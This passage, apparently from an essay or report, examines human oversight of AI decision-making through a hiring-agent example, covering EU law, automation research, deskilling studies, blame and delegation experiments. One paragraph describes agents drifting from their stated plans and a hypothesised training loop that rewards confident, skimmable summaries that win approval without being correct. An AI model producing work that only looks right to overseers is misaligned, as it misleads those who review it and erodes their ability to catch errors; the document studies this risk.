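Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that other people may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be incapable of avoiding a crash, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

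The hiring agent can fail this condition even when everyone involved is conscientious. The vendor's engineers know that it handles employment gaps badly, but they assume that customers check the rejections. The manager accepts responsibility for the rejections but overestimates the agent. Nobody both knows about the weakness and feels responsible for the rejections. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders and count it as a genuine responsibility gap.

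To avoid it, they think users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check feasible. The manager could run the agent on some old applications before giving it four hundred new ones, and the vendor would have to allow this.

Keeping a responsible human in charge is more compatible with delegation than it first appears, because it doesn't require a human to approve everything. A manager who has tested the agent, restricted it to files it handles well and accepted responsibility for the results may have meaningful control without seeing a single rejection. Signing each batch unread would not give the manager that control.

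Keeping a responsible human in charge requires that person to know a great deal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the laws of war in that place, whether an enemy could take control of it, and whether the staff could switch it off in time. They doubt that commanders can currently do all this. They also leave open how reliably a system must respond to human reasons and whose reasons count, so two people could accept both conditions and still disagree about whether a given agent meets them.

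### Human oversight in European law

The European Union has written a version of this view into its AI Act, the general law on AI that it adopted in 2024. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, and recruitment is among the uses on the Act's list, as the briefing *EU AI Omnibus* notes. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers (here, the vendor) must design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the overseers to:

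- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

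Article 26 also requires deployers, in this case the employer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). The manager in the hiring case would therefore need time and training as well as access to the system.

None of these duties applies yet. Those for recruitment and the other listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but weakened a separate duty to train staff. Companies must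 support their employees' understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of it.

The new rules also make a large exception for older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect is covered only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private employer could therefore keep using a screening agent from early 2027 without the new oversight duties, as long as its design stays much the same.

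According to Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, prohibits decisions about people based solely on automated processing of their personal data. It makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorizes it with suitable safeguards, or the person consents. An agent that rejects applicants by itself appears to fall squarely under the prohibition unless one of these exceptions applies.

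A manager's signature might not be enough to keep a decision from counting as automated under the GDPR. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice held that a loan decision formally made by a human can still count as automated if it was decisively based on an automated score. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet all its oversight duties under the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. A manager who approves nearly every rejection the agent proposes would be at risk of this.

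### What the rules assume about people

These laws will protect applicants only if overseers behave in certain ways, and each provision depends on an assumption about psychology that could be false.

| Provision | What has to be true of people |
|---|---|
| Overseers understand the system and monitor it | They can learn where it is weak, and they stay alert when it rarely fails |
| Overseers are aware of automation bias | Knowing about the bias helps them resist it |
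| Overseers can override any output | They use this power, and mostly when the system is wrong |
| Overseers can stop the system | They notice the problem before the harm is done |
| Two people confirm an identification | The second person checks properly instead of trusting the first |
| A human takes part in the decision (GDPR) | That person's judgement makes a difference to the outcome |

Critics such as Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, doubt that people can do what oversight rules expect of them. Laux and Ruschemeier are particularly puzzled by the provision on automation bias, the only psychological bias the Act mentions. The Act explicitly requires the vendor to make overseers aware of this bias, but the employer controls many of its causes, such as workload, training and time pressure. They fear that vendors will simply put a warning in the instructions, which in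 their view would not meet Article 14's requirement that oversight be effective. They also note that a warning could work too well and lead overseers to reject good recommendations, a problem known as algorithm aversion that Article 14 does not mention.

Supporters of human control also assume that people who are formally responsible will feel responsible and act accordingly. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite concerns that dependence on computers weakens people's sense of responsibility for decisions. They argue that a commander who doesn't regard a weapon's actions as their own may lack meaningful control of it, however strict their legal duty.

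Even an alert and conscientious overseer needs to know what counts as a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a vendor whose hiring system is supposed to select women at at least 80% of the rate for men. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system has missed its target, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer might reasonably see no unfairness in this, and European discrimination law, which relies more on context than on statistics, sets no threshold that would settle the question.

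## The case that a human overseer is a weak safeguard

Suppose the company in the hiring case requires the manager to approve every rejection. The manager has one afternoon to review several hundred, so most get a few seconds. The company can then tell regulators that a human makes the final decision, and if an applicant complains, the vendor can say that the manager should have caught the mistake. The approval step better protects both firms from blame, but the applicant with the employment gap still doesn't get an interview.

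Some critics think human oversight often works like this and protects the organization more than the people its decisions affect. They think hardly anyone could do the overseer's job well, so they don't blame lazy managers. They also think that having somebody in the job makes a bad system easier to adopt. Unlike people who favour more delegation, the leading critics don't want to remove the human, but they want organizations to stop treating the human's presence as proof of safety.

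### What automation leaves for people to do

Psychologists described the overseer's problem long before AI agents existed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider operators slow and unreliable, but they can automate only what they know how to program. The operator is left with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

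Taking over from an automated system requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching automatic controls may perform like a beginner. The operator also takes over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than routine operation.

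Operators' knowledge also fades when they rarely use it. They learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching can't replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned by running them manually, which their successors would never have the chance to do.

Someone who takes over also has to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant. An operator responding to an alarm may have only seconds to work out what it is doing.

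Watching the machine is no easier. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep effective attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

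Bainbridge's most serious objection is that engineers install the machine because it decides better than the operator, then ask the operator to check its decisions. She calls this "an impossible task". That seems too strong for many AI systems. The photograph experiment by Fügener and colleagues showed that an overseer who is worse than the machine overall can still be useful if they can tell where the machine is likely to be wrong or the machine flags those cases.

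The hiring manager has more time to act than a plant operator, because an application can safely wait a few days. But the manager still has to watch for rare errors in a long series of sensible decisions, using judgement that gets less practice every year. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or practice on a simulator. She also noted that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little experience of failure. That spending could reduce the savings a company hoped to make by buying a screening agent.

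### How AI agents make oversight harder

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that current agent designs make good oversight difficult from the start. The same person has to use the agent for their own work and guard against its mistakes. The agent produces plans, reasoning, calls to other software and finished work faster than anyone can read them, and often nobody can find out why it chose one step over another. It also asks for permission so often that the user stops paying attention to the requests.

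People cope with overseeing AI by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These are reasonable ways to save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a bug.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry about developers using people's approvals to train or evaluate agents. A tired overseer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training may produce more such summaries, and future overseers will have even less reason to look closely. The feedback loop they describe is still a hypothesis, but it is plausible because training an agent to win approval rewards it for looking right as well as for being right.

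They don't conclude that companies should give up on human oversight. They want developers to build agents around what overseers can realistically do, for instance by having them record their own judgement before they see the agent's. They want employers to give overseers breaks, rotate them and have them regularly do the work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether overseers are still paying attention.

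### Do overseers lose their skills?

Mitchell and colleagues cite mixed evidence that overseeing AI wears down people's skills. They point to older experiments in which operators of automated systems became passive and lost track of what was happening. They also cite work on "intuition rust" among professionals, developers' own accounts of boredom, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The brain study is weak evidence of skill loss, because people who get help with an essay would presumably do less mental work at the time even if their abilities didn't decline later.

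Critics of human oversight draw their most direct evidence from colonoscopy, where doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before the clinics introduced the software, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards.

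But the researchers compared different patients at different times. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections: the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, and the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per examination also didn't fall significantly, though one would expect it to if the doctors had become worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, treats the result as a reason for further research.

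A later trial designed to look for the same effect didn't find it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before using the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. Afterwards their rate was 36.3%, which was no real change from the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

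The Norwegian results are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the fall from 28.4% to 22.4% that Budzyń and colleagues reported. That fall is an odds ratio of about 0.73, just below the 95% confidence interval for the experienced Norwegian doctors (0.76 to 1.12). The comparison is rough, because the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The experienced doctors in Norway also averaged only about 180 examinations each with the software, so a slower decline remains possible. Still, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, calls that study's results reassuring too. Present evidence does not justify telling experienced doctors that AI is making them worse at their jobs.

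There is better evidence that AI stops people from acquiring skills in the first place. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment with 585 participants. Those with an AI assistant solved more fraction problems while they had it, but after the researchers removed it, they solved 71% of the last three problems, fewer than people who had never had it. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 people new to a programming task. Those with AI help did worse at understanding, reading and debugging code, which are skills a person needs to oversee a coding agent.

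*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, although the researchers tried to account for initial ability. People's scores with AI help also overstated how well they would do without it. An employer who promotes the most productive users of an agent to oversee it could therefore choose people who can't do the work themselves.

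These experiments were short, and how people use the AI seems to matter. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that discouraging people from just accepting the AI's answers may help preserve learning, though getting them to learn more than they would without AI is harder. Overall, the findings fit Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators better than the claim that oversight ruins experts. A manager who has read applications for twenty years can probably supervise a screening agent for some time, but someone who has only ever approved its shortlists may never learn what a good application looks like.

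### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an overseer fails, people often blame a person who had limited control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but an operator who serves as a moral crumple zone takes the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Brazil to France, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot couldn't work without them, so it handed control to the pilots and switched off protections that normally prevent a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, probably in panic, and the plane stalled. Pilots learn early in their training to recover from a stall by pointing the nose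 down.

The plane's design made the mistake harder to correct. Neither pilot could feel the other's inputs through the controls, and at one point one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. The nose eventually rose so far that the computer rejected the sensor reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

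French investigators blamed equipment, training and the crew's responses, but American news reports focused on the crew. A typical story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. The two junior pilots had also spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated aircraft, so they had little practice flying manually in an emergency.

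Elish thinks the rules encourage people to blame pilots. US regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the computer controls. Regulators also consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 worked correctly, which left the pilots as the only part of the system that could have failed.

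The pilots made a fatal mistake, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover, so they deserve some of the blame. But it is unfair to blame only them, because other people chose the sensors, the controls and the training. Elish also notes that automation has made flying much safer overall, so a system can be worth having even if its operators are blamed unfairly.

A few famous accidents can't show how common moral crumple zones are, and Elish describes one case that went the other way. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while telling the technician that it had delivered nothing. The press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard of it. Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly in the immediate aftermath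 of a publicized accident. A biased screening agent would probably come to light more slowly, through statistics or a lawsuit, so the hiring manager may be less exposed than a pilot. (Experiments on whom observers blame test this more directly.)

### Green's case against oversight requirements

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents from around the world. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people.

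An agency can easily get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having somebody sign them. Giving officials discretion is a stronger safeguard, but they often use it badly. They can trust a system too much or overrule it for bad reasons. Police in London believed that matches from a facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

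None of the documents precisely defines "meaningful" oversight, though it sounds like a stricter requirement. They suggest that overseers should be able to overrule the system, understand it and avoid relying on it too much. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires much the same abilities. Judges could already overrule the software, and Green cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. Training reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it.

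Green's second objection is that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias but relied on judges to use the scores with discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that scores are useful only if they can change sentences, and then they raise all the original concerns.

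Organizations can also use an overseer to take credit for a system's successes while avoiding blame for its failures. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match, but Green thinks more responsibility lay with the people who decided to buy such an inaccurate system and use it almost entirely on Black suspects.

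Green wants agencies to justify a system before they use it. The proposal would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, agencies would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Humans decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | Humans decide alone |
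| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides most or all cases | Humans decide, with help from the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If the plan involves a human overseer, the agency would also have to show that oversight works. It would run experiments with ordinary people, then with the officials who would do the job, and keep monitoring them after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could use the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use without the city council's approval.

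Green's proposal is for governments, but an employer could adopt the testing. It could put 40 known mistakes among the agent's 400 recommendations and count how many its managers correct in a normal afternoon. If they correct only six, the employer can't honestly call their approval a safeguard. Green doesn't say how many would be enough.

The proposal's weakest part is that it doesn't hold existing human decisions to a test comparable to the one for algorithms. Where the evidence is unclear, Green would leave the decision to people by default. Advocates of delegation can reasonably object that an agency might then reject a mediocre algorithm and keep officials who do worse. A fair test would compare the officials alone, the algorithm alone and the two together.

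### When a weak check is better than none

One reply to the critics is that an overseer who catches some mistakes is better than none. If the screening agent misjudges 40 applicants and the manager corrects ten of those decisions, ten people get fairer treatment, even though the manager missed the other 30.

This reply is right if the overseer corrects more harm than they cause and the organization would have used the same system anyway. Suppose the manager corrects 10 of the system's 40 errors but also overturns 4 good decisions. The review helps, because the total falls to 34. If the manager overturned 15 good decisions, the total would rise to 45, and the applicants would be better off without the review.

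Suppose that without a human reviewer, the company's lawyers would have insisted on restricting the agent to files it handles well, leaving only 25 errors. With the manager reviewing its decisions, they accept the unrestricted agent. The manager still reduces the errors from 40 to 34, but applicants are worse off than they would have been with the restricted agent and no reviewer. This is the best argument that human oversight can do harm even when the overseer is useful. We don't know how often this happens, because it depends on what organizations would have done without a reviewer.

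Overseers are more likely to help when they know something relevant that the system doesn't. Green cites an evaluation of software that scores reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there overrode many of the software's errors, probably because they knew things about some families that the score left out, like Meehl's observer who knows about the professor's broken leg. A manager who sees only the agent's summary of an application doesn't have this kind of extra information.

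A weak check is also worth having when stopping the system does little harm and letting it continue could be disastrous. An overseer who notices only one in ten dangerous actions may easily justify their salary if each action could destroy a company's records and a false alarm wastes five minutes. This works for an agent that can safely pause, but less well for an aircraft, which somebody has to keep flying while they find out what is wrong.

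Even a check that reduces harm can be unfair to the person doing it. A manager who has an afternoon to review an AI agent's work and corrects ten of its 40 mistakes may take the blame for the other 30, although no one could have found them all in that time. The company could keep the benefit of the check and avoid this unfairness by accepting responsibility in advance for the mistakes that a competent manager would probably miss.

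## When people hand a decision to an AI and when they keep it

How readily people delegate matters to all three views. Oversight is needed only if a manager lets an AI agent reject people, and a manager who is glad to be rid of that decision will probably oversee the agent badly. Advocates of delegation think people refuse to delegate too often. Those who want a responsible human in charge have more reason to worry about people who delegate to escape responsibility.

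People tend to object when researchers ask them whether a machine should make decisions about somebody's life. But several experiments have found that people are more willing to hand their own decisions to an AI than to another person, although most still keep the decision themselves.

### Objections to machines making moral decisions

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies with online participants, mostly from the US and Canada. In the first, some participants read that a human driver would make the life-and-death decisions in a new car, and others read that a computer program would. They rated how acceptable this was from 1 to 5. The human driver averaged 4.33 and the program 2.80. In the second study, which concerned parole decisions, a panel of experts averaged 3.42 and a supercomputer 1.80.

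Participants may have expected the machine to decide badly, so Bigman and Gray told later participants the outcome of the decision. In one story, a boy hit by a car will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer decides to operate. When the boy died, participants rated the doctor's acceptability as the decision-maker at 2.81 and the computer's at 1.91. In a separate study where he recovered, the ratings were 3.43 and 2.71. Participants therefore found a computer whose patient recovered about as acceptable as a doctor whose patient died, although the two studies described the decision-makers slightly differently.

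Bigman and Gray think people object because machines seem to lack a mind, meaning the ability to think and plan and the ability to feel. Participants rated HealthComp far below the doctor on both, and these ratings accounted statistically for much of the difference in acceptability. When the researchers gave HealthComp an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, ratings of its ability to feel rose from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5, but participants did not find it significantly more acceptable as a decision-maker. The researchers suggest that a computer with feelings also unsettles people, which could have cancelled out the benefit. That may be true, but the experiment gives little direct support to their explanation of why people object.

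Greater accuracy had a much larger effect, at least when people could see the comparison. In another study, participants chose whether the doctor or HealthComp should decide about the surgery. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%, 72% chose the computer and 28% chose the doctor.

When participants rated only one decider, however, those who read that it succeeded 95% of the time found it no more acceptable than those who read 75%, although all of them were told that doctors average 75%. This is a problem for a company that hopes to reassure applicants by publishing its screening agent's accuracy. Applicants may also need to see the managers' error rate for comparison, which few companies would want to publish.

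People were also more open to a machine that only advised. Of 100 participants, four wanted HealthComp to decide, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone, and 64 wanted the doctor to decide after hearing the computer's recommendation.

### Readiness to take advice and to delegate

In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Participants made numerical estimates and forecasts, such as how popular a song would become. Their preference for the algorithm weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than other people did, and were less accurate as a result.

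People who follow advice still make the decision themselves, so Logg and colleagues' results don't show that people would let an algorithm act for them. Candrian and Scherer tested delegation directly. In all three of their studies, people preferred delegating to an AI over delegating to a human, especially when the decision could lead to losses.

Two ideas from economics may help explain why people would hand a decision to an AI more readily than to another person. A control premium is what people will give up to keep making a decision themselves. A social risk premium is the extra reward they want before accepting a risk that depends on another person instead of on chance. Somebody who hands their savings to a broker can lose money because the market falls or because the broker cheats them, and people particularly dislike being cheated. An AI can make mistakes, but people may not expect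 it to cheat them, so they have one less reason to keep the decision.

Candrian and Scherer also found that making the delegate's decision process transparent increased delegation to humans but not to AI. This would fit the social-risk explanation if transparency reassured people about a human delegate's motives and they were less suspicious of the AI's motives.

The advantage may shrink as AI systems behave more like people. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) cites research in which people who saw an AI as an agent, and not just a tool, were more averse to being betrayed by it. People are more likely to see an AI that way if it negotiates and sends emails on its own than if it is a forecasting formula.

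### A real choice between two charities

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports the most informative experiments on delegating a moral decision. The experiments had 5,639 participants, and the decision had real consequences for many of them.

The first study had 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, Germany. They had 20 seconds to choose between donations to two well-regarded charities. If they did nothing, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for one child's mosquito net. They could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International, enough to give vitamin A to seven children. The experimenters carried out the choices of about one participant in ten. Participants' own pay didn't depend on what they chose.

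Before choosing, half the participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and half could delegate it to another participant, drawn at random, whose choice the experimenters would copy. They learned nothing about how the AI or the other participant would decide, and anyone who delegated would never find out where the money went. Of those who could delegate to the AI, 17% did so, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to a person.

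The second study, with about 4,800 adults in Germany and the US, found the same preference. 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a person. In a smaller follow-up with 592 Americans, the figures were 18.6% and 11%. Some participants in the follow-up were explicitly told that the other person had already chosen and wouldn't have to do anything. Only 11.6% of them delegated to that person, so people weren't avoiding the human delegate to save a stranger the work.

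Most participants kept the decision, whether they could delegate it to an AI or to a stranger. They delegated to an AI more often than to a stranger, but even with an AI available, 83% in the first study and 72% in the second decided for themselves.

Hüholt and Szech didn't find the wider gap between delegation to an AI and to a person that Candrian and Scherer reported for losses. They asked some participants which of two donation vouchers to destroy instead of which donation to make. Delegation to the AI was about the same for losses (16.2%) as for gains (17.7%). Delegation to a person was higher for losses (9.0%) than for gains (4.5%), which would narrow the gap, though this difference could be chance. One possible reason the gap didn't widen is that none of these losses fell on the participants themselves.

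### Do people delegate to avoid responsibility?

To test whether people delegate to avoid responsibility, Hüholt and Szech made the decision hypothetical for half the participants in the second study. Someone who wants to avoid responsibility has more reason to delegate when children will actually receive the money.

People delegated the real decision to the AI more often than the hypothetical one (29.7% against 25.9%), as Hüholt and Szech had predicted. But they delegated the real decision to a person less often (15.9% against 20.7%), which the researchers hadn't expected. The gap between the AI and the person was about 5 percentage points for the hypothetical decision and 14 for the real one, and more than half of the increase came from people being less willing to rely on a stranger. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people feel a duty to decide for themselves if a human is going to decide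 at all. Someone who hands the choice to an AI can say that it uses a different and perhaps better method, but that excuse is harder to make when handing the choice to a random participant.

Hüholt and Szech's measure of responsibility is harder to interpret. After deciding, participants rated how responsible they wanted to be, how responsible they felt, and how much of a moral obligation they had to make such a decision. On a five-point scale, people who delegated to a person averaged 0.76 points lower than people who kept the decision, and people who delegated to the AI averaged about one point lower. Hüholt and Szech conclude that responsibility falls more when people delegate to an AI than to a person.

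The averages implied by their own regression, with the overall column weighted by how many people delegated, suggest a different explanation:

| Available delegate | Kept the decision | Delegated it | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4.13 | 3.13 | 3.85 |
| Another participant | 3.97 | 3.21 | 3.83 |

People who delegated to the AI rated their responsibility nearly the same as people who delegated to a stranger. Most of the extra difference comes from those who kept the decision, who gave higher ratings when the alternative was an AI. Perhaps more of the people who cared little about deciding delegated when the alternative was an AI, so those who kept the decision were a more conscientious group. The overall averages fit this explanation, because people who could delegate to an AI didn't rate their responsibility any lower than people who could delegate to a stranger.

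The experiment also can't show that delegating makes people feel less responsible. As Hüholt and Szech acknowledge, people who wanted less responsibility to begin with may have been more likely to delegate. To settle this, researchers would have to assign some people to delegate and others to decide.

Participants also rated how well an AI could make moral decisions, including choices like this one. Among those who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 out of 5 when the decision was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical. Among those who could delegate only to a person, the average was 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt and Szech think people convince themselves that the AI is better at moral decisions because this gives them an excuse to avoid a hard choice.

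If they are right, a manager would be most tempted to overrate the screening agent when rejecting someone is most painful. The experimenters assigned people to the groups at random, so the difference isn't just due to AI enthusiasts being more likely to delegate. But the difference is small, and participants could also have reasoned that a university wouldn't let a useless AI give away real money. The typical participant still doubted the AI even when the decision was real, since 2.81 is below the middle of the scale.

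People's own explanations don't settle why they delegate to an AI. In the first study, 30 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, but only one of the 27 who delegated to a person said this. Only 13 of the 68 mentioned handing over responsibility, compared with 12 of the 27. People seem to delegate to a stranger to escape responsibility and to an AI because they think it is good at the job. Hüholt and Szech would reply that believing in the AI's ability lets people avoid admitting that they want to escape responsibility.

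People who found the choice harder were more likely to delegate it, with both kinds of delegate. In the second study, 41% of people who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 17% of those who found it very easy. This looks more sensible than how people handled the hardest photographs in the experiments by Fügener and colleagues, although those photographs had correct answers, whereas two people who disagree about mosquito nets and vitamin A may both have good reasons. Somebody who delegates a painful choice between good options may feel relieved without getting a better decision.

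(A less innocent motive is that an AI may make it easier to cheat, which the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes.)

### Why some studies find reluctance and others readiness

Bigman and Gray found that people object to machines making moral decisions, while Hüholt and Szech found that people prefer a machine to a person as a delegate. The studies differ in several ways at once.

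| Study | What participants did | Human alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigman and Gray, successful surgery | Rated how acceptable the decider was | A doctor | 2.71 for the computer, 3.43 for the doctor |
| Bigman and Gray, choice of decider | Chose who should decide | A doctor with a 75% success rate | 7% chose an equally good computer, 72% a better one |
| Hüholt and Szech, first study | Decided or delegated | A random participant | 17% delegated to the AI, 6.75% to the person |
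| Hüholt and Szech, second study | Decided or delegated | A random participant | 27.8% delegated to the AI, 18.3% to the person |

**Judging and deciding.** Hüholt and Szech point out that their participants had to make the decision themselves, while Bigman and Gray's judged somebody else's. Delegating lets a person escape a hard choice, a benefit that an observer doesn't get. They cite an experiment by Freisinger and Schneider (2024) about a fictional layoff. In it, the people affected preferred a human to decide, and people deciding on their own behalf were more willing to delegate to AI than people deciding for somebody else. In the hiring case, the manager may welcome the agent while the applicants object to it.

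The explanation is plausible, but Hüholt and Szech didn't test it, because they never asked observers whether an AI should allocate the donations. A large review also gives some reason to doubt it. In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants and found that preferences for AI were more pronounced in people's attitudes than in their behaviour. One might expect the reverse if people objected to AI in principle but welcomed it when they had a decision to make. The comparison is only indirect, because people can also have attitudes about their own decisions and act on someone else's.

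Bigman and Gray compared machines with doctors, army officers and panels of experts, whereas Hüholt and Szech compared an AI with a random person who probably knew no more about malaria than the participant did. Hüholt and Szech argue that expertise matters less when a moral question has no right answer, but people might still trust a doctor or a charity worker more than a stranger.

The alternative people compare the AI with is probably the most important difference between the studies, because it explains most of the apparent conflict. Someone can, without contradiction, prefer to decide for themselves, prefer an AI to a stranger, and prefer a doctor to an AI. Logg and colleagues' results also fit, since their participants liked the algorithm less when the alternative was their own judgement. A manager might rather give four hundred applications to an agent than to a temp, but still prefer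 an experienced recruiter to both. A good test would give people the same real decision and let them choose whether to keep it or hand it to an AI, a stranger or an expert.

Qin and colleagues argue that people prefer AI to humans only if they think it is more capable and see no need for the decision to take account of someone's individual circumstances. On average, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 otherwise. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no — even when AI is right* (2025) gives the example of patients who prefer a human doctor to a more accurate AI for identifying skin cancer, because they feel medical decisions require an understanding of their particular case.

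Qin and colleagues' two conditions predict when people prefer AI better than some simpler ideas do. In their supplementary analyses, how analytical or emotional a task was didn't predict this preference. But the two conditions leave a lot unexplained. Although the average for tasks that met both conditions was again 0.27 with eight outlying results removed, the researchers would expect 80% of similar studies to fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find a preference for humans.

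The donation experiments don't fit the two conditions well either. Participants on average doubted that an AI could choose better than they could, yet they delegated to it more than to a human stranger. Qin and colleagues could reply that participants had even less confidence in the stranger's ability to choose.

Research on lotteries suggests that people don't always want an AI to adapt to them. According to TWI Kreuzlingen's *trust in interactions with ai systems*, a research summary from a Swiss economics institute, most people were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that maximized the average payoff. Clearly fewer delegated to one designed to infer their preferences from their earlier choices. An investor may find a simple rule easier to accept than an algorithm's estimate of their taste for risk.

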